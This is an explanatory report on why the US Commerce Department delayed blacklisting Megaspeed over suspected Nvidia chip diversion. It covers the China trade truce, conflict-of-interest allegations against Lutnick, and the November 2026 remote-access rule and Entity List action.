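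### What force does a spoken instruction have?

A spoken instruction from the president to a cabinet secretary is a valid order. The Constitution gives the president the executive power, and no general law requires him to put directions to his officials in writing. Congress made the Commerce Secretary responsible for keeping the list, but under the Export Control Reform Act the secretary does this on the president's behalf. Lutnick would therefore have had little basis for claiming the decision was his rather than Trump's.

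A presidential instruction of this kind binds officials but not exporters. Trump reportedly said "Let's get it done" on 5 November, but this did not change the law on sales to Megaspeed. Suppliers that had not needed a licence before still did not need one until BIS acted.

The instruction also does not fit neatly into the listing procedure, which gives the president a decision only after two appeals, and nobody is known to have appealed. The procedure may allow some flexibility, because under another part of the regulations the committee "generally" makes these decisions (BIS does not define the exceptions). But Trump did not need an exception, because he could have told the heads of Commerce, State, Defense and Treasury to have their representatives vote that evening. According to Axios, all four were with him in the Oval Office.

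A written order would have had no more legal force than a spoken one, but it would have been much harder to evade. It could have named Megaspeed, specified a listing and set a date. An offer to "develop some options" would then have made little sense as a reply. Kessler and the committee's chair could have read the order instead of relying on Lutnick's account of what the president wanted. Trump could still have changed his mind, but somebody would have had to withdraw or amend the document, so the other departments would probably have heard about it.

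Nobody could have gone to court to enforce either kind of order. The 1995 order on appeals expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. Only the president could make Commerce act quickly, although Congress could put pressure on it.

### What could Trump have done?

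The simplest remedy was to set a deadline and have someone check that Commerce met it. Rubio was well placed to do this. As National Security Adviser he was responsible for following up on the president's national security decisions, and as Secretary of State he ran a department that could propose Megaspeed to the committee. Trump could also have given the instruction to Kessler directly.

If that failed, Trump could have dismissed Lutnick. A president can remove a cabinet secretary without a specific reason or the Senate's consent. White House officials reportedly discussed dismissing him in November, but Trump kept him.

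Trump could also have bypassed Commerce. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared a national emergency to block a foreign company's property and its dealings with Americans, and the Treasury normally administers such sanctions. Sanctions would have been considerably harsher on Megaspeed than a listing, and Trump would have needed an emergency declaration that covered its conduct. But they would have put Bessent in charge of the response.

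Trump is not known to have used any of these remedies between May and early November. Commerce's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, three days after the reported White House order. Officials may already have had a draft ready, but the timing suggests that a firm order from the White House could get a rule published quickly.

### Refusal, delay or a change of mind?

In its headline, Axios accused Lutnick of stalling. The refusal it reports came in a meeting with Bessent and others, and cabinet secretaries cannot give one another orders. The story does not describe Lutnick openly refusing an order from Trump.

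Lutnick's offer in November to come back with options looks more like delay, at least if Trump had just ordered a listing. But Commerce must have spent part of the next 18 days preparing the rule.

The months between May and November are harder to judge because nobody has reported the result of the private meeting that one official described to Axios. A president can withdraw a spoken approval as easily as he gave it. If Trump told Lutnick to wait, that instruction replaced the approval, and Lutnick's muttered "I need to check with the president" was reasonable. Whether Lutnick was ignoring Trump or had persuaded him, the delay would have looked the same to the other departments, because nothing appeared in the Federal Register.

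Trump's behaviour makes it somewhat more likely that he had wavered or did not much mind the delay. If he approved the same action in May, August and November, he presumably learned at least twice that his earlier approval had not been carried out. A president who badly wanted Megaspeed listed would probably have demanded an explanation by August, or at least set a date. Caputo and Curi ended their story by calling Trump "the ultimate decider".

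The committee's records could settle part of this. If State or Defense proposed listing Megaspeed in the spring and the chair never circulated the proposal, Commerce broke its own rules. If the committee approved the listing in the summer and BIS did not publish it, Megaspeed was in the same position as DeepSeek. If the first proposal came after 5 November, the other departments had complained about the listing for months before any of them formally requested it.

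## Why might Lutnick have held the action back?

By 8 December 2026 Lutnick had not publicly explained why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for so long. The best-supported explanation is that he feared China's reaction. Several news organisations cited sources who described him saying this, and Trump voiced the same fear in public. The other explanations are inferred from his views on chip sales, the criminal case, or his family's business.

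### The trade truce of October 2025

The truce began when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. It ended a month of escalation that a US export rule had helped to start. On 30 September, BIS published the affiliates rule, which brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries of listed companies under US controls. On 9 October, China announced its widest controls yet on rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and electronics. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. At Busan, the US agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs, and China agreed to suspend its October controls.

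China had already shown how much damage it could do with rare earths. Fortune's *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that it supplies around 90% of the world's total. When Beijing stopped exporting them earlier in 2025, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, industries in the US and Europe froze. That May, Washington widened its own controls to cover products including chip-design software and aircraft parts, then scaled them back to get China to resume magnet exports. So Lutnick had seen the US tighten export controls twice in 2025 and retreat both times. He may well have thought that acting against one Singapore company was not worth risking a third round.

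Commerce's actions fit this explanation. In November 2025 BIS suspended the affiliates rule and took one Chinese entity off the Entity List, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in a Federal Register rule titled *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

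Kessler signed that rule, and Commerce filed it at 4:15 p.m. on 5 November. According to Axios, Lutnick and his colleagues went to the Oval Office about 45 minutes later. The docket number suggests Commerce had been preparing the extension since at least 27 October, so it was probably not a response to the quarrel over Megaspeed. But the extension makes Lutnick's warning to Trump that afternoon easier to understand. A central US concession in the truce had been four days from lapsing, and his department had just renewed it for only two months.

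The gap of more than a year in new listings also fits the timing of the truce. The last additions before the gap seem to date from early October 2025, a few weeks before the Busan meeting. More than 100 other companies that the committee had reportedly approved for listing were also waiting, so Megaspeed seems to have benefited from a general freeze.

### Did the truce rule out a listing?

No published term of the truce is known to stop the US from listing individual companies, and other parts of the government kept blacklisting Chinese ones. In late October 2026, a week before the Oval Office meeting, the US added three Chinese entities to a separate list that bars imports suspected of involving forced labour. China's commerce ministry condemned the decision and promised "necessary measures", according to *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms* (Xiong, 2026).

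Bessent and Greer also thought the US could list Megaspeed and keep the truce. Their view deserves some weight because they negotiated with Beijing and would have had to repair the damage if they were wrong. Megaspeed's registered owner was not Chinese, so Washington could present the listing as action against a suspected smuggler in Singapore. That argument would be weaker if the action also covered Chinese companies, and BIS eventually listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex alongside Megaspeed.

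The public record has some examples to support the other officials' answer, reported by Caputo and Curi, that China was already doing what he feared:

- In June 2026 China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten US companies. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. China also shut 46 firms out of government procurement, as Tao and Qi (2026) reported in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.
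- In August it tightened controls on drone parts, opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and placed six US entities on a countermeasure list. *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (Global Times, 2026) also carried a warning from the commerce ministry that new US restrictions would bring further countermeasures.

So the officials were right that the truce had not stopped China from retaliating. But these examples also partly support Lutnick, because China presented both rounds as responses to US restrictions on Chinese companies. A Megaspeed listing in May or August might have provoked similar retaliation, though that would have been much milder than a trade war. China's own commerce ministry called the August measures "generally restrained", and neither round was nearly as severe as the rare-earth cut-off of 2025.

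Lutnick had a diplomatic reason to wait each time. Trump was in China in mid-May. In August Beijing was threatening more countermeasures, and the two sides held trade talks from 20 to 23 September to prepare for a meeting of their leaders. In early November the suspensions were about to expire and Trump was due to see Xi. Any one of these could justify a delay of a few weeks, but another meeting or deadline was nearly always coming up, so an official who waited for a quiet moment would probably never have listed Megaspeed.

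### What did China do after the listing?

Events in late November tested Lutnick's prediction. The US first issued the remote-access rule, which affected far more companies than a listing of Megaspeed would. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US went on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Six days later, on 23 November, the US Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, Apex and the others.

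Under the truce, China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, along with stricter checks on graphite. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have punished Washington by letting it lapse. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reported that on 24 November Beijing instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. No Chinese retaliation aimed specifically at the listing was publicly known by 8 December.

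Beijing may have decided on the extension before it knew about the listing. Two weeks earlier, it had also extended its suspension of measures against 11 US companies by two months, which *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (Global Times, 2026) attributed to the September talks. The extension is also short, and China could still respond when the suspensions expire in January.

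Lutnick could not have known any of this in May, when the risk may have been greater. But he had reportedly told Trump that a trade war would follow, and over the next month the US took two such actions without starting one. His fear was reasonable, but he seems to have overestimated the danger.

### Would sparing Megaspeed keep China dependent on US chips?

Lutnick has argued in public that the US gains from selling China some of its chips. In July 2025 he told CNBC that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Gordon. The argument is that engineers who learn Nvidia's software and build their products on it will find it expensive to switch, but that if Washington cuts them off, they will write for chips made by China's Huawei and their spending will help Huawei catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had pressed this case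 for years, and Caputo and Curi wrote that he had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick. Huang also had direct access to Lutnick, and Axios reported one of their meetings in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets Lutnick amid China scrutiny*.

Taken far enough, the argument could apply to Megaspeed. A Chinese lab that trains its models on smuggled Blackwells depends on Nvidia's software just as much as one that buys its chips legally. On that view, smuggling does little harm and may even help keep Huawei out.

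Lutnick is not known to have said this, and it contradicts what he has said. He defended selling China older and weaker chips but ruled out selling it the best ones, and more than half of the chips Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells.

Chinese dependence on US chips is also useful to Washington mainly if Washington can threaten to stop the supply. It can refuse the next H200 licence, but it has no such control over a server already smuggled into Shenzhen. Smuggled chips also bring in no tariff revenue and compete with the sales that Lutnick's department had licensed.

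An official could support chip sales to China and still want Megaspeed listed, as Bessent did. In August 2025 he defended the sales on much the same grounds, saying he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

The dependence argument works better as a defence of remote access. If Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, they still use American technology, and the hardware stays where the US has a better chance of finding it and cutting off supplies. Lutnick may have been slow to act because he saw Megaspeed as a rental business. That view would have been plausible in 2025 but harder to hold after May 2026, if he read the intelligence memo.

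### The criminal case and Nvidia's no-sell list

A government can have good reasons not to blacklist a company while prosecutors are investigating it. Suspects who learn from the announcement what officials believe may destroy records, move servers or leave the country. Commerce had reportedly paused its own inquiry late in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, so its officials might have been wary of other steps that could disrupt the case.

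There is little sign that Lutnick held the action back to protect the criminal investigation. Nobody has reported that prosecutors asked Commerce to delay a listing, and by 2026 little secrecy was left to protect. BIS agents had interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025, and The New York Times and Bloomberg had published long investigations of Megaspeed by the end of that year. Commerce then listed the company on 23 November 2026 with the criminal investigation still open, two weeks before prosecutors unsealed the indictment that mentions it. If a listing would not harm the case in November, Commerce would need to explain why it would have done so in August.

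Commerce may instead have thought Nvidia had already solved the problem by putting Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. But Megaspeed bought mainly from server makers and kept ordering from them. Commerce had reason to check for such orders because it had already asked Nvidia about its indirect sales.

Commerce is not known to have argued either point in public. It came closest in the joint statement of 17 November, which mentioned both the investigation and the no-sell list. As summarized in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the statement gave neither as a reason for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List. Commerce also has not said what further information it was reportedly waiting for.

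### The family firm

Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald from 1996 until he joined the cabinet in February 2025. His sons now run the firm, which has connections to Nvidia's business. It has held a large number of Nvidia shares and has worked for data-centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese customers.

The fullest case against Lutnick is in a letter that three senior House Democrats sent on 17 November to his son Brandon, the chairman of Cantor Fitzgerald (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They asked whether the commerce secretary had compromised national security "to make money for his adult children and Cantor Fitzgerald". They noted that White House and intelligence officials had begun scrutinising Jensen Huang's links to Megaspeed's former chief between September 2025 and March 2026, and that Cantor cut its Nvidia holding by about 49% in the same period. Their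 theory is that Lutnick's inaction propped up Nvidia's share price while his family's firm sold shares.

The firm disclosed that it held 1.78 million Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026, down from 3.57 million, according to CNBC figures in *Lutnicks Familienfirma halbierte ihren Nvidia-Bestand* (Dobler, 2026). The Democrats said it held just over 3.5 million shares, worth more than $1.3 billion, when Lutnick was confirmed. That valuation cannot be right, because Nvidia was trading at about $140 a share that month, which would make the shares worth roughly $500 million. The larger figure may include options or refer to a different date.

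Cantor says its Nvidia holding fell because clients closed swap positions, according to *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026), The Dispute Index's summary of the public claims on both sides. In a swap of this kind, a firm promises to pay a client whatever Nvidia's shares gain, and usually buys the shares to cover the promise. When the client ends the swap, the firm sells them. The client therefore takes most of the gain or loss, and the firm earns a fee.

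If swaps offset most of the 3.57 million shares, Cantor had much less to lose from a fall in Nvidia's price than the Democrats suggest. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because US investment firms' quarterly reports list their shareholdings but not the swaps that offset them.

The timing also fits poorly with the Democrats' theory. The known reduction in Cantor's Nvidia stake was complete by the end of March, before the May memo and the first reported approval. It overlapped with the earlier pressure on Lutnick to act against Megaspeed, which began in autumn 2025. But a firm with advance warning of a scandal would probably have sold everything, and according to the Democrats, Cantor still held hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock when the scandal became public.

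The data-centre business is a more direct conflict of interest. The New York Times reported on 15 November that one of Cantor's clients is Bitdeer, a Singaporean company due to operate a data centre in southern Malaysia that will rent Nvidia computing power to a Chinese technology giant. According to the summary in China Money Network's *China Chip Loophole Puts Howard Lutnick and Cantor Ties under Scrutiny* (2026), Cantor was a sales agent this year for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion, and had helped with an earlier one of up to $250 million. Meanwhile, Lutnick was drafting rules for this kind of data centre and had argued for a milder version that would do less harm to Nvidia's sales.

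This gives his family's firm an interest in weak rules on remote access, but no obvious interest in protecting Megaspeed, which competed for the same Chinese customers. Listing Megaspeed might even have sent some of those customers to Bitdeer. The conflict would matter more to the delay if the action Trump approved in May or August was a broad rule on data centres, which is possible given Axios's wording.

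According to Commerce and press reports, Lutnick's ethics commitments required him to give up his stake in Cantor and stay out of matters involving the firm. He transferred the stake to trusts for his adult children. This kept the money in the family, but such transfers generally satisfy federal law. The main conflict-of-interest statute bars officials from matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, but not those of an adult child. Recusal from Cantor's affairs also would not normally stop him from making decisions about Megaspeed or writing industry-wide rules.

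The Commerce Department says Lutnick has complied with all his ethics agreements, makes decisions in the interests of the United States, and does not discuss the department's business with his sons. Cantor has called the Democrats' claims inaccurate.

No public evidence ties the holdings or the data-centre clients to the delay. The Times also said there was no public evidence linking Cantor's investments to Lutnick's deliberations, and that the data-centre work was a small part of the firm's business. In their letter, the Democrats ask for records that might show a connection but do not claim to have found one.

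The letter also points out that Trump reported buying up to $5 million of Nvidia stock in May 2025, days before his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. If owning Nvidia shares were enough to explain inaction, Trump would have had a more direct motive than Lutnick for as long as he held the stock.

### Trump's own doubts

Lutnick may have held back because he thought the president wanted him to, or would soon change his mind. Trump had made the truce and had overridden his party's China hawks to allow H200 sales. Trump's public warning on 16 November of a "blow-up with China" was also similar to Lutnick's own. If the two had already agreed on this in the summer, the delay was the president's policy.

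Mollman (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* that the White House was still expressing complete confidence in Lutnick on 7 December, two weeks after the listing. The White House had at first told him not to attend a Senate hearing on the affair, according to three people cited in EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026). It may have wanted to spare him a hostile hearing, or it may have worried that senators would ask him under oath what Trump had told him. Presidents of both parties have resisted letting close advisers describe private conversations, so the instruction is only slight evidence that Trump shared responsibility for the delay.

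Some evidence from November suggests that Lutnick's reluctance was his own. The BIS press release announcing the remote-access rule described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Departments rarely announce that someone else wrote their rules, and Commerce seems to have been distancing itself from a stricter policy than Lutnick had wanted, when the White House had already decided to go ahead. This does not establish what Trump wanted in May or August, when he may have been as hesitant as Lutnick.

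## What did Commerce do later in November, and what does it change?

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect, making it harder for data centres abroad to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Together, the two measures make it very hard for Megaspeed to buy new chips and harder to keep its old ones running, but they don't take away any chips it already has. All of Megaspeed's publicly known purchases came before Trump's first reported approval in May, so the delay after that date may not have let the company get many more chips.

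### The seven companies

BIS filed the listing rule on the afternoon of 23 November. The rule took effect that day and was published in the Federal Register two days later. The Japanese report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reproduces the names and addresses. BIS did not explain how the companies are connected, so the descriptions below come from company records and press reports.

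| Company | Listed under | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company, formerly 7Road International |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent, the shell company of Tan Yong Pong |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | A customer of Megaspeed, owned by Alibaba |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | Malaysia | The subsidiary that did most of the buying |
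| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Another Malaysian subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | An Indonesian subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | The Thai subsidiary |

BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, at the same three addresses as Speedmatrix, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry responded the next day that the firm was not a Malaysian entity and neither ran a data centre nor rented space in one in Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). BIS may have made a mistake, or the Indonesian company may have received goods at Speedmatrix's addresses. One of those addresses, unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor, is in the same block as MSFusion's, unit B0341.

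All seven companies face a licence requirement for every item covered by US export rules, with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way to a port on 23 November to fill a real order could still go through on the old terms if they arrived by 23 December. A server still in a supplier's warehouse that day did not qualify, even if Megaspeed had already paid for it.

### What did BIS accuse them of?

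BIS listed all seven companies for a risk of diversion, a weaker ground than past or present involvement. As Bot Mutiny pointed out, BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place, nor did it identify any chips, sites or buyers.

Liang quoted another sentence in the filing that sounds much stronger, describing the companies as "determined by the US government to be acting contrary to" American interests. BIS uses this standard language for listings in general, so the sentence about risk is a better guide to what the committee decided about Megaspeed. The weaker ground was also convenient because BIS did not have to assert something that prosecutors might later have to prove to a jury.

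BIS did not name a parent company for Apex, but it almost certainly belongs to Alibaba. The rule gives an address on Bras Basah Road, Singapore. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex is registered there at Lazada One, a building that Alibaba leases with its shopping subsidiary Lazada. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026) also described Apex as Alibaba-owned, and Alibaba disputed the listing, as an owner would.

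Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said it would fight it. It also said Apex has "never diverted" restricted chips, as quoted in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). That denies smuggling but leaves open whether Apex rented computing power from Megaspeed, as the internal contracts suggest. Such rentals were generally lawful when the contracts were signed. Alibaba's legal options are limited because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. Alibaba can ask the committee to remove Apex from the list, but removal requires a unanimous vote.

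The listing changes less for Apex than for Megaspeed. Because Apex has a Chinese parent, exporters already needed a licence to send it advanced chips and could expect a refusal. They now also need one to send it an ordinary American router. Alibaba is not on the list, and a subsidiary's listing does not extend to its owner.

### Why on 23 November?

Commerce listed Megaspeed 18 days after Trump reportedly told his officials to get it done, 12 days after Axios reported the delay and 10 days after Bessent complained about it on television. Officials did not publicly explain the timing. BIS announced the remote-access rule in a press release but had not issued one about the listing by the morning of 25 November, Japan time, according to 日本時事新聞.

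There was already evidence of the risk that BIS cited. Its own inspector had found Nvidia equipment in boxes in Malaysia in September 2024, and Bloomberg had reported the missing Blackwells in December 2025. The committee may have seen new evidence, since prosecutors unsealed their indictment of Shuwei Shao only two weeks after the listing. But Trump's reported order and the bad publicity are enough to explain the timing.

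BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, but on 24 August 2026 it published two rules, one removing a Turkish company from the list and the other removing two addresses of a company in Hong Kong. Trump's second reported approval also came that August. BIS could therefore still draft and publish changes to the list in the summer of 2026, which makes it harder to blame the delay on a breakdown in the procedure.

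### How does the remote-access rule work?

BIS can control the movement of goods, but it has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows this position without abandoning it. BIS now requires a licence to ship the chips or change their use when the purpose is to supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

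A company counts as Chinese for this purpose if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau. The same restrictions apply to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Someone supplies advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips |
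| A data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold with chips it already has | The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer |
| A data centre was already doing this before the rule | The data centre, within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027 |
| Someone sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of these countries | The sender, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |

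The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. These quantities are small for this trade. If Megaspeed rented Alibaba all 2,248 H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres, the total would be about 24 times the threshold.

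Operators cannot stay under the threshold just by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, as Morrison Foerster explained. But BIS counts separate sites individually, and the firm advised operators with several sites to consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers apart from the rest. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 300 Blackwells in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training a large model, which needs chips close together, but fairly well for running a finished one.

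The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for viewers, because it considered them less of a security threat. This exception may prove important because Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, which runs social media apps, both need such systems, and the chips that run them can also train language models. An official looking at a server rack from outside cannot easily tell whether it is recommending products or training a model.

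Much of the rule, like the older controls, depends on what the supplier knows. BIS now expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. This helps against careless sellers but less against a buyer with a nominee owner, which some people suspect Megaspeed has.

The licence requirement for five named countries does not have this weakness. A supplier sending Blackwell servers to a Singaporean-owned data centre in Johor now needs a licence because they are going to Malaysia, whoever the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider such applications case by case. It allowed the commerce secretary to add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, posts that Marco Rubio held at the same time.

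New advanced chips for Megaspeed's Malaysian business therefore already needed a licence four days before the listing. The listing meant that licence applications that might have been approved would almost certainly be refused, and it extended the licence requirement to everything else the company might buy from American suppliers. In May or August, when no such rule existed for Malaysia, a listing would have made much more difference to its chip purchases.

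### What happens to the servers Megaspeed already has?

Megaspeed can keep running its servers for now. That could change if prosecutors showed that the original exports were illegal, for example because Megaspeed was secretly Chinese-owned. BIS rules bar anyone from selling, financing, moving or servicing goods they know were exported illegally, so even repairing the servers could then be an offence.

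Upkeep is the more immediate difficulty. A large cluster needs a steady supply of replacement chips, memory, cables and fans, and Liang noted that listed companies may find it harder to get spare parts from the United States. Megaspeed could buy some parts from suppliers outside the reach of US rules, or take them from its own machines. Its capacity would then shrink gradually.

The licence requirement also covers software and support, such as an update that a supplier gives only to its customers or an American engineer's confidential technical help with a broken cluster. The export rules generally do not cover software that has been published for anyone to use and pass on, so Megaspeed can keep using open-source tools. Many companies will refuse even business that remains legal, because BIS has warned that "transactions of any nature" with a listed company carry a red flag.

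Megaspeed could still sell its servers without triggering the Entity List restrictions, because a listing applies when the listed company is the buyer, recipient, middleman or end user, but not when it is only the seller. The remote-access rule would still apply, so a Malaysian buyer would need a licence for the chips, while the Malaysian branch of an American cloud company might only have to meet reporting conditions. A cautious buyer would want proof that Megaspeed had acquired the servers lawfully.

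Megaspeed's remaining way to buy openly would be through a sister company that BIS has not named. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a new subsidiary of Swiftdata could legally buy American power supplies or networking equipment for its own use. It would need a licence to pass them on to Speedmatrix, even if the two were next door. A new subsidiary also would not help much with advanced chips in Malaysia, because the licence requirement there covers nearly every buyer without an American parent.

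The listing may have its quickest effect through Megaspeed's landlords, although the list binds them only if they supply covered goods. According to Tan, Malaysia said the day after the listing that its investment authority would advise all data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice is not legally binding, but an operator that depends on government approvals and American chips will probably follow it. DayOne cut its ties with Speedmatrix after the listing.

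Malaysia had its own reasons to help, because BIS had threatened in the remote-access rule to impose import restrictions and worse treatment under US export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a news conference in Canberra that he did not want his country to be "used and abused as a conduit" around the American rules, according to a CNBC report quoted by Bot Mutiny.

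Evictions could, however, make smuggling easier, because servers packed in crates are easier to smuggle than servers running in a data centre where the landlord can watch them. Anyone trying to keep the chips out of China would want a list of serial numbers before the servers were moved. Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the company maintains it did "lawful business".

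### What changes for Chinese customers?

Listing Apex does not by itself stop Alibaba from renting chips, because BIS still does not treat renting as an export to the customer. The remote-access rule matters more, because it requires data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold to get a licence by 17 February or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy next year's chips.

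The threat is weaker for Megaspeed, which has been under severe export restrictions since 23 November. If it has little hope of buying new chips anyway, it loses less by continuing to serve its Chinese customers with the chips it already has. BIS will consider applications under the remote-access rule case by case, but approval for a company on the Entity List seems unlikely. The loss of Megaspeed's landlords may do more to end the service than the deadline will.

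BIS probably chose this penalty because of a legal difficulty. It can treat a data centre's new rental to a Chinese company as a transfer because the use of the chips changes, but if the data centre keeps renting to the same customer, neither the chips' location nor their use changes. BIS may have doubted that it could punish continued rentals directly, and threatened to withhold future chips instead.

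The rule does not necessarily cut off the larger Chinese AI companies completely from overseas data centres. BIS can grant licences, smaller rentals remain under the threshold, and data centres outside the five named countries can still buy chips without a licence if they have no large Chinese customers and no other controls apply. The 90-day period gives Chinese companies a reason to do as much training as they can before mid-February.

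American cloud companies may gain because they can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, while local competitors have to apply and wait. The American companies still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, so their advantage is mainly in serving other customers.

### What did the delay cost?

The answer depends heavily on when the delay began. By autumn 2025, other officials were pressing Commerce to act, but Trump's first reported approval came in May 2026.

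Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million worth of Nvidia hardware after June 2025, when Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. Speedmatrix agreed in July 2025 to pay Aivres a similar sum, $804 million, for 249 GB300 modules, so that order may account for much of the hardware. The modules cost about $3.2 million each, so they are probably complete racks of 72 chips, which would make the order nearly 18,000 chips.

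A listing in June 2025 could have blocked most of this, because Aivres is an American company and would have needed a licence that it had little chance of getting. But nobody has reported that other departments were asking for a listing that early. Some of the hardware had presumably arrived by the autumn, when they were asking for one.

Less is known about later imports. Customs data include a batch of Blackwells in November 2025, and Speedmatrix's recorded purchases continue until February 2026. Those purchases total at least $4.8 billion for Speedmatrix alone, about $200 million more than Bloomberg's count for the whole group up to November. If the two counts are comparable, Speedmatrix bought at least $200 million more over the winter, but it is far from certain that they are. At the July price, $200 million would buy about 60 racks, or some 4,500 chips, which a listing in autumn 2025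 could have stopped. That number would exceed the new threshold many times over, but it is small next to the 68,000 Blackwells that Megaspeed already had.

The published records stop in February 2026, and no later purchases by Megaspeed are publicly known. So there is no public evidence that Megaspeed bought any chips in the months between Trump's first reported approval and the listing. But it would be surprising if the company had suddenly lost interest after buying so much for two years. It may have run out of suppliers, money or floor space by then, or its later purchases may not have come to light.

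The indictment does not show much additional harm from those months of delay either. A listing affects sellers who check the list, but prosecutors allege that Shao and the others hid who the servers were for. The authorities had also charged two of the alleged conspirators in March 2026, so this supply route had probably closed before Trump reportedly approved anything.

The delay after May probably helped Megaspeed more by letting it keep using its chips than by letting it buy more. Malaysia moved to warn data centres against dealing with Megaspeed within a day of the listing, and it might well have done the same in May. Without a listing, Megaspeed could keep renting out its servers for another six months, with American parts and support and no official warning to the data centres that housed them, and its Chinese customers could keep training models. How much they gained depends on how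 many of the chips were running, and Nvidia's inspectors had seen only a few thousand of the Blackwells in data centres the year before.

The delay would have done much more harm if the action Trump approved in May was a general rule on remote access, which is consistent with Axios's wording. Such a rule would have applied to every large data centre with Chinese customers, not just Megaspeed's. Oracle's deal to lease chips to Tencent alone involved 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, while Megaspeed is known to have imported about 136,000 chips of all kinds in its whole history. Six months of unrestricted deals of that size would have given Chinese companies far more computing power than Speedmatrix could have bought in the same period.

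Malaysian customs could answer part of the question by checking what Speedmatrix imported between March and November 2026. The trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether the company re-exported any chips, so officials may already have the records.

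## What has Congress done about it?

By 8 December 2026, Congress had questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its top lawyer, got a date for Lutnick to testify publicly, and moved close to passing three measures on chip exports. Lawmakers can press officials and companies to explain the delay, but they can add a company to the Entity List only by passing a law. The three measures would probably not have forced Commerce to decide on Megaspeed.

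### Who is asking, and for what?

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned Lutnick about Megaspeed in a letter on 13 October 2025, seven months before the intelligence memo of May 2026 and more than 13 months before the listing. On 6 December, Cotton told CBS's *60 Minutes* that something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce, and questioned why the department had acted only after the scandal about Jensen Huang became public, as Mollman reported.

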